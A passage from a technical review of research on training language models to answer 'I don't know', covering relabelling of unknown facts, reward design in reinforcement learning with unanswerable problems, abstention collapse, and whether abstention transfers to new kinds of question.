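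Sampling errors of this kind lose few right answers, because the model seldom gets such questions right, but grading errors can lose more. Gekhman and colleagues graded answers by exact match with the reference, and when they checked 100 answers that didn't match, 6 were paraphrases of the reference and 4 were correct but more specific or less specific than it. If a model can reliably answer a question but always words the answer differently from the reference, every attempt is marked wrong, and the new label trains the model to say "I don't know" to a question it can answer.

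Training can also cause false abstentions when similar questions have opposite labels. For example, only the name changes when "Where was X born?" is asked about a footballer the model knows and then about one it doesn't. A training step that makes "I don't know" more likely for the unknown footballer will tend to do the same for other names the model represents similarly, including those whose answers it knows.

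The form of the question may have a similar effect. In the EntityQuestions training data, PaLM 2-S did not know 53 per cent of the answers to "Where was X born?" but only 5 per cent of the answers to "Which country is X located in?" If a developer relabels such data as it stands, the model can reduce its loss by abstaining more often on all birthplace questions, including those it can answer. Gekhman and colleagues removed this cue by giving every form of question the same share of unknown answers. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues measured how many false abstentions, if any, either effect causes.

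There is better evidence that a model's knowledge shifts during training, so that labels based on the original model go out of date. In Yang and colleagues' basic version, the model abstained on 9.9 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, which is 7.3 per cent of all questions. That leaves at most 66.4 per cent of all questions right from before. But its accuracy was 71.3 per cent, so nearly 5 points must have come from questions that it had previously got wrong. (A small part of this could be replies that profess ignorance and then give the correct answer, which Yang and colleagues counted as correct.)

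Gekhman and colleagues saw a similar change when they compared two models fine-tuned on questions known to different degrees, without any abstention labels. On test questions from the middle level of knowledge, the model trained only on the highest level was 60.1 per cent accurate, and the model trained on the middle level was 69.9 per cent accurate. Fine-tuning can therefore make half-known facts easier to retrieve. If some of those facts had been labelled "I don't know", the same training would have been teaching the model both to produce them and to withhold them.

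### Remedies with measured effects

Of the remedies Yang and colleagues compared, stating confidence in words had the smallest downside. Compared with basic relabelling, it cut unsupported answers by 11 points and added less than one point of false abstention. They suggest that stating confidence may help by reducing the harm from training on weakly known facts, but they did not test this separately.

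Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, tried to remove the uncertainty about what the model knows. They froze the original parameters of Llama 3 8B and trained two small adapters. The first learned facts about invented people and things. They then froze it and trained the second to answer questions using those facts.

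To teach the model to abstain, they made several versions of the first adapter, each missing different facts. If the fact needed to answer a question was missing, they set the target to "I don't know". The same question therefore had an answer as its target with one version and "I don't know" with another, depending only on which facts the model had stored. They removed the first adapter before testing the model on real questions, hoping that the second adapter had learned to respond according to whatever facts were in the model.

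They compared this with an R-tuning baseline that split real questions into known and unknown:

| Real test questions | R-tuning baseline | Two adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Known, answered correctly | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| Known, abstained | 35.5% | 33.6% |
| Unknown, abstained | 85.3% | 85.6% |

All three figures improved only slightly. The method makes the abstention labels for the invented facts almost error-free, but the model still abstained on a third of the real questions it knew the answers to. This suggests that noisy labels are not the main cause of false abstention here. Instead, what the second adapter learned about invented facts may carry over only partly to facts from pretraining.

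Liu and colleagues also varied how often each fact appeared in the first adapter's training data, and used "I think it might be" as the target for facts that appeared only a few times. On real questions, the model tended to produce this wording for names with a moderate number of Wikipedia page views, and "I don't know" for more obscure ones.

### Tracing abstention to single training examples

Refusal-aware tuning starts from questions chosen to test knowledge, but in an ordinary instruction dataset, the replies that encourage or discourage abstention are scattered among tens of thousands of others. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find these replies by fine-tuning four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from a public dataset and ranking every example by its influence on abstention.

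The ranking uses an influence function, which estimates how the trained model would change if one example had slightly more weight:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the average log-probability the model gives to abstaining on 300 separate questions where it should abstain. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on example z, and H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when the weight on z changes. If I(z) is positive, more weight on z should make abstention more likely.

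Luo and colleagues took 1,600 examples, or 2.5 per cent of the data, from each end of the ranking. One example from the supposedly helpful end asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply declines because she is fictional. One from the supposedly harmful end asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply compares them fluently. They then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, replacing the replies with general statements of not being able to answer, or replacing them with offers to help. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

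Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the replies as abstentions increased abstention in all four models, and rewriting them as offers to help reduced it. The difference may arise because deleting 1,600 replies leaves 62,400 others, most of which give an answer, whereas rewriting adds 1,600 abstention labels.

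These are the results of rewriting the supposedly harmful examples as abstentions:

| Model | Recall, original data | Recall, random examples rewritten | Recall, selected examples rewritten | Precision, original → selected | Accuracy, original → selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 66.3 → 61.7% | 63.6 → 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 74.6 → 63.8% | 69.1 → 68.5% |
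| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 49.3% | 72.5 → 71.7% | 66.8 → 68.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 77.0 → 67.7% | 70.1 → 70.0% |

(For Gemma, rewriting the supposedly helpful examples worked better and raised recall to 62.8 per cent.)

The choice of examples clearly matters, because the same number of abstention labels had much less effect on random examples in three of the four models. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models did not simply become more reluctant to answer in general, citing a rise in every model's F1 score, which combines recall and precision. But F1 does not count the answerable questions that a model rightly chose to answer. Accuracy, the share of all questions on which the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining, barely changed. For OLMo 2 7B, the three measures together imply that the false-abstention rate rose from about 11 to about 25 per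 cent, while recall rose by 16 points, so the model abstained much more often but was hardly better at choosing when to abstain.

This may be because the rewriting ignored what each model knew. Influential examples got an abstention label even when the model had learned their correct answers. Most of the 300 questions used for the ranking had false premises or answers that nobody knows, so the results may not apply to obscure birthdays.

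A ranking from the smallest model also worked on the other three, though the size of the effect varied. Reusing that ranking would reduce the computation needed for the search on large models, because influence scores take a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues cite two other refinements of refusal-aware tuning, both by Zhu and colleagues in 2025. One changes the training data according to what the model knows and how training progresses, and the other uses gradients to select and weight the examples.

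### Losing abstention in later fine-tuning

A model that has learned to abstain can lose this ability when a developer later fine-tunes it on new facts. According to *Don’t Make It Up*, conventional fine-tuning can shift the model's internal activations far from their earlier values, and the model then invents answers where it used to express uncertainty. Most research on forgetting has missed this because it checks whether the model still performs well on earlier data.

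The same paper's remedy, SEAT, uses sparse tuning to limit the change in activations and perturbs the entities in the training data to keep new facts from becoming entangled with other knowledge. On real and synthetic data, SEAT preserved more of the model's earlier abstention than other methods did, and the model still learned the new facts. Relabelling is less of a one-off task than the four steps suggest, because every later round of training on new facts can undo it.

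### A year instead of a date

A model that answers "I don't know" leaves out anything it partly knows. For example, it may be unsure of the day and month someone was born but sure of the year. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give the year in such cases.

Their main training data covers the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people. For each question, they sampled 20 answers from the model and set the target to the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported. If the answers gave different days but agreed on the year 1879, the target was 1879. If they agreed on a country but not a city, the target was the country. The target was "I don't know" only if no value at any level had enough support.

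Ellinger and Groh score a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. A correct date scores between 0 and 1, depending on how much it narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

score = ln(1,000/w) / ln(1,000 × 365),

where w is the width of the answer in years. An exact date scores 1, a year 0.54 and a decade 0.36. An exact date with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the model is certain of the year, the exact date is the better choice only when p is above 0.77. If it is unsure of the year as well, and has nothing coarser to offer, giving the year beats abstaining when the year has more than a 65 per cent chance of being right.

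After fine-tuning, accuracy on dates rose in all four models tested, by between 9 points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 42 points (LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest). Some of this gain is automatic, because a correct year counts as right and is easier to produce than a correct full date. For a fairer comparison, Ellinger and Groh cut the original models' answers down to a single level of detail, such as the year, and picked the level that scored best on the test questions. The three smaller models still scored higher after fine-tuning.

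The targets depend on whether the model's answers agree with one another, not on whether they are correct. Asked 20 times for Maren Tolquist's birthday, a model might give 20 different dates, nearly all of them in the twentieth century. The procedure would then treat "the twentieth century" as something the model knows about her. Restricting this part of the training data to prominent people makes this error less common, but answers can still agree because they reflect what is typical of people in general rather than knowledge of one person.

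## Reinforcement learning with 0 to 50 per cent unanswerable problems

A developer who relabels unknown facts has to find out which facts each model has learned, and the labels go out of date as the model learns more. A mathematics problem with a necessary number missing avoids both difficulties, because no model can solve it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) mixed such problems into the reinforcement learning data and varied their share from 0 to 50 per cent.

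### How solvable problems became unanswerable

The raw material was DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Song and colleagues kept 300 for evaluation and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite some of the others so that they no longer had an answer. Their prompt described five kinds of edit:

- deleting a necessary condition;
- making a condition vague, so that "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles";
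- adding an impossible condition, such as a machine that produces cans "every 0 minutes";
- asking about someone the problem doesn't mention, such as how many marbles Johnson has after Brittany, Alex and Jamy share theirs;
- deleting the question itself.

The prompt also told o3-mini to avoid words such as "unspecified" that would reveal the edit, and to try solving the new version. If no reasonable edit was possible, o3-mini could leave the problem unchanged.

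Two of the authors then reviewed 300 random samples from o3-mini and from GPT-4o, an alternative editor. They judged 86.93 per cent of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 66.78 per cent of GPT-4o's. Many of GPT-4o's edits left the problem solvable or obviously broken. The two reviewers agreed only moderately, which is understandable with olympiad problems. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.519, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The o3-mini figure means that about one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems was faulty. If a faulty problem still had an answer, the reward taught the model to abstain on something it could have solved.

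One example shows how hard it can be to judge whether a problem is answerable. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. The edited version omits "beginning with 1". A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with unanswerable problems abstained because it concluded that infinitely many sets fit the description. Only four sets do, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. The model was right to abstain, but its reason was wrong, and the reward depended only on the final reply.

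### The reward and the four models

A response scored 1 if it correctly answered a solvable problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Abstaining on a solvable problem therefore scored the same as a wrong answer, whereas Kang and colleagues had subtracted points for errors.

Every problem, solvable or not, came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the model could not use the instruction to tell the two kinds of problem apart. The instruction also made some abstentions likely from the start of training. However, the results may not hold for models without explicit permission to abstain.

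Song and colleagues trained four models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B had only been pretrained, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already follow instructions. Training lasted 200 steps of 1,024 problems each, or about five passes through the data. Edited problems replaced solvable ones, so the total number of problems was the same at every mixing ratio.

### Abstention and accuracy at five mixing ratios

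The next table gives the average abstention rate on three sets of unanswerable questions and the average accuracy on five sets of solvable mathematics problems. Most of the figures are approximate because they were read from learning curves.

| Model | Measure | 0% | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Abstention | 15% | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% |
| | Accuracy | 49%* | 49% | 49% | 49% | 43% |
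| Qwen2.5-7B | Abstention | under 20% | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| | Accuracy | 55% | – | 50%* | – | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Abstention | 10–20% | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| | Accuracy | 50–53% | 50–53% | 50–53% | 50–53% | 50–53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Abstention | 20–25% | 20–25% | 75%* | – | 98% |
| | Accuracy | 36% | – | 32%* | – | 25% |

(An asterisk marks an average calculated from the separate test results, and a dash marks a point that the paper plots without stating a number. The readings for Llama at 0 per cent conflict with the paper's table of results, which gives 0 or 1 per cent on each of the three tests.)

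Training with 1 per cent unanswerable problems had almost no effect on any model. At 10 per cent, the three larger models abstained on most unanswerable questions, but the 1.5B model had learned almost nothing, and its abstention rate on the edited competition problems rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. At 30 per cent, the 1.5B model abstained on about 90 per cent of unanswerable questions on average, with no clear loss of accuracy. At 50 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama were 10 and 11 points less accurate than with no unanswerable problems.

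Song and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained on solvable problems, but the accuracy figures give an upper limit. When 10 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 88 per cent of the school word problems in GSM8K, so it abstained on at most 12 per cent of them. It abstained on 81 per cent of the flawed word problems in another set, UMWP. This difference of at least 69 percentage points is good evidence that the model had learned to abstain selectively on mathematics of this kind.

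### Why the ratio matters

Under this reward, abstaining is worthwhile only if the model has enough evidence that a problem is unanswerable. How much evidence it needs depends on the share of such problems in training. The following calculation is not in the paper.

Let u be the share of unanswerable problems in training, and a the model's chance of solving a problem if it is solvable. While working on a problem, the model may find signs of a flaw, such as a quantity it cannot determine. The likelihood ratio L is how many times more often such signs occur in unanswerable problems than in solvable ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a problem with such signs is unanswerable are L × u/(1 − u).

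Abstaining scores 1 if the problem is unanswerable. Answering scores 1 with probability a if it is solvable. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when

L > a(1 − u)/u.

| Chance of solving the problem (a) | u = 1% | u = 10% | u = 30% | u = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose the model ends up with an undetermined quantity in 60 per cent of unanswerable problems and, through its own mistakes, in 6 per cent of solvable ones. L is then 10. If the model would otherwise have an even chance of solving the problem, it should abstain at a mixing ratio of 10 per cent but guess at 1 per cent. The evidence is the same in both cases, but at 1 per cent the undetermined quantity is much more likely to come from the model's own mistake than from the problem.

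A value below 1 means that abstaining is better even without any sign of a flaw. When 50 per cent of problems are unanswerable, this is true of every problem that the model isn't certain to solve, so a model that couldn't tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones would do best by abstaining on everything. The four models still solved about 25 to 50 per cent of the solvable problems, so they must have been detecting many of the flaws.

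For problems that the model solves only one time in ten, the value is already below 1 at a ratio of 10 per cent. The reward therefore encourages the model to abstain on very hard problems as well as flawed ones, although it contains no abstention label for the hard ones. Those abstentions lose few correct answers, because the model would have got nine in ten wrong.

The formula could explain the sudden change in the 1.5B model. The model solved about half the test problems, so if the strength of its evidence is between 1.2 and 4.5, it should guess when 10 per cent of problems are unanswerable and abstain when 30 per cent are. The change could also come from how the model learns.

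### Abstention has to occur before it can be rewarded

The calculation identifies the best policy but doesn't show how quickly a model will learn it. The speed depends on how often the model already abstains on unanswerable problems, because the algorithm can reinforce only responses that occur. At a mixing ratio of 1 per cent, a step of 1,024 problems contains about 10 unanswerable ones. If the model abstains on 2 per cent of those, it receives a reward for abstaining about once every five steps, or 40 times over the run. At a mixing ratio of 30 per cent, it would receive about six such rewards per step. The 1.5B model seldom abstained on mathematics at first, so it may have needed more chances to be rewarded for abstaining.

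Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that the same mixing ratio can have very different effects on two versions of a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One version went straight into reinforcement learning. The other first learned from 5,000 worked examples by a stronger model. Both then trained on data with 0 to 30 per cent unanswerable questions and a reward only for correct answers. The results on ordinary, answerable questions were:

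| Unanswerable in training | Directly: right | Directly: wrong | Directly: abstained | After examples: right | After examples: wrong | After examples: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 45.7% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 45.4% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 44.5% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% |

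For the first version, raising the share of unanswerable problems from 0 to 20 per cent removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 40 to 50 per cent removed fewer than one. The second version hardly abstained at any ratio, probably because the worked examples had made abstention so rare that the algorithm had little to reinforce. But when Zhang and colleagues instead gave this version a reward of 0.2 for abstaining on any question, it abstained 23.9 per cent of the time.

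In an experiment in *KARL*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first trained with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, and stopped abstaining entirely. The reward then changed to favour abstention on questions the model couldn't answer. The model still abstained on none of the test questions and got 44.5 per cent of them wrong, because it never produced an "I don't know" for the new reward to reinforce.

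### From mathematics to factual questions

Song and colleagues also claim that abstention carried over from mathematics to factual questions. They tested the models on 1,032 questions without known answers from the SelfAware dataset, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B abstained 1 per cent of the time after training on solvable problems alone, and 94 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable. The corresponding figures were 9 and 99 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1 and 70 per cent for Llama, and 16 and 35 per cent for the 1.5B model. Song and colleagues conclude that the models used reasoning to recognize the limits of their knowledge, and did not rely only on surface features of the questions.

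The change in behaviour is large, even though the training problems included no factual questions. But all five answerable test sets consisted mainly of mathematics, so the evaluation didn't test how these models responded to factual questions they could answer. A model that said "I don't know" whenever a question wasn't about mathematics would score 100 per cent on this part of SelfAware, but it would decline to give Einstein's birthday as well as Maren Tolquist's.

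Qwen2.5-7B abstained more often on SelfAware (94 per cent) than on the edited competition problems it had trained for (73 per cent). This gives some reason to suspect a general reluctance to answer unfamiliar kinds of question, though SelfAware's questions, such as those about aliens, may just be easier to recognize as unanswerable. Only a test with answerable factual questions could distinguish the two explanations.

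In a later experiment, reported in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a trained Qwen3-4B model scored at least 79 per cent on SelfAware and on the edited mathematics problems, but the evaluation again used only the unanswerable questions from each. Other experiments have tested transfer with answerable questions from the new domain.

### Reasoning training without unanswerable problems

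Training on solvable problems alone reduced abstention in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 per cent of the flawed word problems in UMWP before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Abstaining never scores under this reward, while even a poor guess has a chance of being right.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in models trained by other developers. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The reasons a model should abstain include false premises, missing context, outdated information and answers that nobody knows. They extended the benchmark to mathematics and science by taking problems from existing tests and deleting everything before the final question.

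They compared two reasoning models with the general assistants they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often on average, and also abstained less often on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. When s1.1 reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained just as often on one set of flawed problems and less often on another.

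This comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the developers of both reasoning models used supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published checkpoint after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. It then declined in the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. They suspect that rewarding clear-cut correctness affects how models handle uncertain questions. For questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

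The benchmark's scores contain some error because Llama 3.1 8B classified responses as abstentions or not, and it was right 88 per cent of the time on a sample that people had labelled. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was generally high. A suitable instruction raised recall in both reasoning models and ordinary assistants without much loss of precision, so the reasoning models had not entirely lost the ability to abstain.

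### Three-way rewards

Adding unanswerable problems is one way to reward abstention. Another is to give abstention a score between those for a right and a wrong answer on every question, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which questions the model can answer.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the reward that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value, r, for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5 instead of the usual 0 therefore lowers the threshold from 50 to 25 per cent.

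*KARL* reports tests of the version with r = 0 on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, alongside a two-way reward that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else:

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Two-way reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
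| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL's own method | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

(The models are Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.)

The two-way reward eliminated abstention and produced the most right answers. The three-way reward cut wrong answers far below their earlier level, but it also cut Qwen's right answers by nearly half.

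### How a model comes to abstain on everything

The runs reported here are the better ones. When each training step used only 64 questions, Llama quickly began abstaining on every question under the three-way reward and stopped learning.

*KARL* attributes this collapse to how the algorithm compares responses. The model produces eight responses to each question, and the algorithm subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the eight rewards vary. Suppose six responses are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The algorithm therefore makes abstention more likely, and the group contains no correct answer that would push the model towards answering.

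Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions outnumbered the other kinds of group that affect abstention. If one of the six wrong answers had been right, it would have received +2.12, but the abstentions would still have received +0.71. Each training step on a group with only wrong answers and abstentions makes abstention more common and right answers rarer, even on questions the model can sometimes answer.

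Dividing by the standard deviation also means a tiny reward for abstaining can have a large effect. If a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention 0.05, the two abstentions in the first group still get +1.73. This may explain why, when Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the search model that had not seen worked examples abstained on 99.9 per cent of questions and answered none correctly. Its average reward was about 0.05, although the same model without that reward had answered 49 per cent correctly. Zhang and colleagues also point out that "I don't know" is much easier to produce than a search with several steps.

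*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* gives three conditions, each necessary for collapse in the class of models it analyses. First, answering everything must score worse than abstaining on everything. Llama and Qwen met this condition on Natural Questions because only 41 and 34 per cent of their answers were right, below the 50 per cent threshold. Second, the model must be able to abstain during training. Third, the decision to abstain must depend on a mechanism shared by all questions, so that pressure to abstain on hard questions spreads to easy ones. If the model could adjust its decision for each question separately, it would learn to abstain only on the hard ones.

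Developers usually add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, but the proof shows that this pull fades as the model stops answering, which is when it is needed to prevent a collapse. Both the effect of the reward and the pull of the penalty are proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as wrong answers disappear, so the training curve looks like progress. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, abstention spread within ten training steps to questions the model could still solve.

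The same analysis shows that a developer may not get the threshold they chose. A penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer should make a model answer only when it is at least 82 per cent likely to be right. But answers can become so rare that a group of eight contains at most one. That answer then gets +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, whatever the penalty, so the threshold becomes 50 per cent.

### Rewards that follow the model's success rate

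The method in *KARL* is meant to prevent collapse by basing the reward on what the model can currently do. If any of the eight responses to a question is right, abstentions and wrong answers both score −1. If none is right, abstentions score +1. In the first half of training, half the questions use the two-way reward instead, so that the model gets better at answering before the pressure to abstain becomes strong.

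Compared with the fixed three-way reward it was designed to replace, the new method gave both models more right answers but also more wrong ones. Right answers rose by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 5.2 for Llama, and by 14.4 and 19.1 points for Qwen. If wrong answers count against a model as much as right answers count for it, Qwen does slightly better with the fixed reward. The new method scores far higher on the paper's own reliability measure because that measure heavily penalises frequent abstention.

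The method also doesn't reliably distinguish questions that the model can't answer from those it barely tried to answer. If seven of the eight responses are abstentions and the only attempt is wrong, the abstentions are rewarded. Smaller groups make this problem worse because they allow fewer attempts. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, four attempts all fail 41 per cent of the time, but eight all fail only 17 per cent of the time. Llama abstained on 56.8 per cent of questions with groups of four and 40.6 per cent with groups of eight.

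Another experiment in *KARL* varied the difficulty of the training questions, which is similar to varying the mixing ratio. After training on questions the original model could answer about 40 per cent of the time, the model abstained on 40.6 per cent of the test. After training on questions it could originally answer about 10 per cent of the time, it abstained on 38.6 per cent. But after training on questions it could originally answer about 90 per cent of the time, it abstained on only 0.5 per cent and got 51 per cent wrong. In that last case, nearly every group contained a right answer during training, so the model almost never received a reward for abstaining.

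Zhang and colleagues instead measure the model's success rate p on each question before training and set the reward for abstaining at 1 − p^γ. They then adjust the reward during training if the model abstains more or less than expected. At their preferred setting of γ = 0.2, before any adjustment, answering is the better choice when the model has at least about a one in four chance of being right. With this method, the search model that had seen worked examples got 52.9 per cent right and 27.9 per cent wrong. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it got almost the same share wrong, 27.3 per cent, but only 48.8 per cent right.

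In *TIAR*, the reward for abstaining falls from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds, passing through 0 at a success rate of 50 per cent. This is a response to the fixed threshold of the three-way reward. However, the expected reward for answering is also 0 at 50 per cent, so the two choices are still equally good at that rate. The new reward changes how strongly the better choice is favoured on either side of it.

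The timing of a reward may matter as much as its size. *Honesty Is a Race* recommends starting with a high reward for answers that a program can check, so that the model gets better at them, and only then lowering it. On logic problems where the model could take a guaranteed reward instead, this order kept the share of checkable verdicts at 67 per cent or more in three runs. When the reward for checkable answers was lower from the start, the share fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and never recovered above 47 per cent.

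*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* proposes training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and states its confidence, c. It earns a reward for being right, plus 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, a program replaces any answer whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold with "I don't know". The developer can change the threshold without retraining, and the model can't collapse into abstention because it always has to answer.

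None of these rewards depends on whether the model has a good reason for abstaining, which was the weakness in the blackboard example. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) addresses this with a training mix in which about 30 per cent of the problems are the edited ones from Song and colleagues. On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. It loses 1 point for abstaining on a solvable problem, but there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

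With these numbers, a model with an even chance of solving a problem needs much stronger evidence before it abstains. The likelihood ratio must be above 3.5 if the model can name the flaw and above 11.7 if it can't, compared with 1.2 under the original reward at the same mixing ratio. Liang and colleagues also measure how often the model abstains on answerable questions, using a test that covers mathematics, medicine, fact-checking and other subjects. But they had fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples from the same range of subjects before reinforcement learning, so its behaviour outside mathematics can't be attributed to the mathematics problems alone.

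## Whether abstention carries over to new kinds of question

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" to one set of unanswerable questions may have learned to notice when it lacks an answer, or it may have learned to recognize something those questions share, such as their subject or wording. Testing it on questions from the same source can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers need to use another kind of question and include some that the model can answer. Song and colleagues' test on factual questions included none that the model could answer.

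### Passages on the wrong subject

Much of the evidence comes from tests in which the model must answer from a supplied passage, as many assistants do with passages found by a search program. The program usually returns something on the right subject even when no document contains the answer, as is often the case. Researchers building the Natural Questions dataset from real Google searches found no relevant passage for 50.5 per cent of their initial questions.

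Neeman and colleagues taught models to abstain by pairing questions with randomly chosen passages and setting the target to "unanswerable". The models then abstained on about 99 per cent of new random pairs. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) suspected that this result depended on how little the passages had to do with the questions. They trained T5-XL, an older Google model, on the same kind of data, then tested it on more misleading passages written by ChatGPT. For "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", one passage praised the performance without naming the actor. Another described Jack Gleeson, the correct answer, painting in his Dublin apartment, but didn't mention the role.

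These are the abstention rates when the passage did not answer the question:

| Training data | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage mentioning the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions and random pairs | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

When trained only on random pairs, the model almost never abstained if the passage was on the right subject. In its training data, a passage without the answer was nearly always on a different subject from the question. Comparing subjects is easier than looking for the answer, and it gave the right label almost every time, so training did little to teach the model to look for the answer. Such a model would probably abstain if asked to find Maren Tolquist's birthday in an article about coal mining, but would give a date if the article described her schooldays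 without giving her birthday.

A model's existing knowledge can also interfere with abstention. In another experiment, Abdumalikov and colleagues used a version of T5-XL trained without any abstention labels. They gave it passages that discussed the question and mentioned the correct answer without connecting the two. The model copied the correct answer 70.7 per cent of the time, gave an answer that wasn't in the passage 26.5 per cent of the time, and abstained 0.4 per cent of the time. When they replaced the correct name with another of the same type, the model copied the replacement 60.2 per cent of the time, so it seems to have relied partly on its memory.

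### SQuAD 2.0 and closely matched questions

SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, makes it harder to rely on the subject of the passage. It combines about 100,000 answerable questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with more than 50,000 unanswerable ones. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions to closely resemble answerable ones. Unanswerable questions make up about a third of the training set and about half of the test set.

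One of the questions asks which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy. The paragraph says that pharmacy organizations in the Netherlands often use the bowl, but not that any country has stopped. It names the symbol and several countries, so a model that checks only for the right subject and the right type of answer will find both.

Adding these SQuAD 2.0 questions raised T5-XL's abstention rate on passages that were about the question but didn't answer it from 1.1 to 99.9 per cent, and a smaller model, T5-Large, improved just as much. This is good evidence that random pairing had left the models poor at detecting whether a passage contained the answer. It is weaker evidence that SQuAD 2.0 made them good at it, because Abdumalikov and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained when the passage did contain the answer. ChatGPT wrote test passages only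 for the unanswerable cases, so a model that abstained on every ChatGPT-style passage would have scored 100 per cent.

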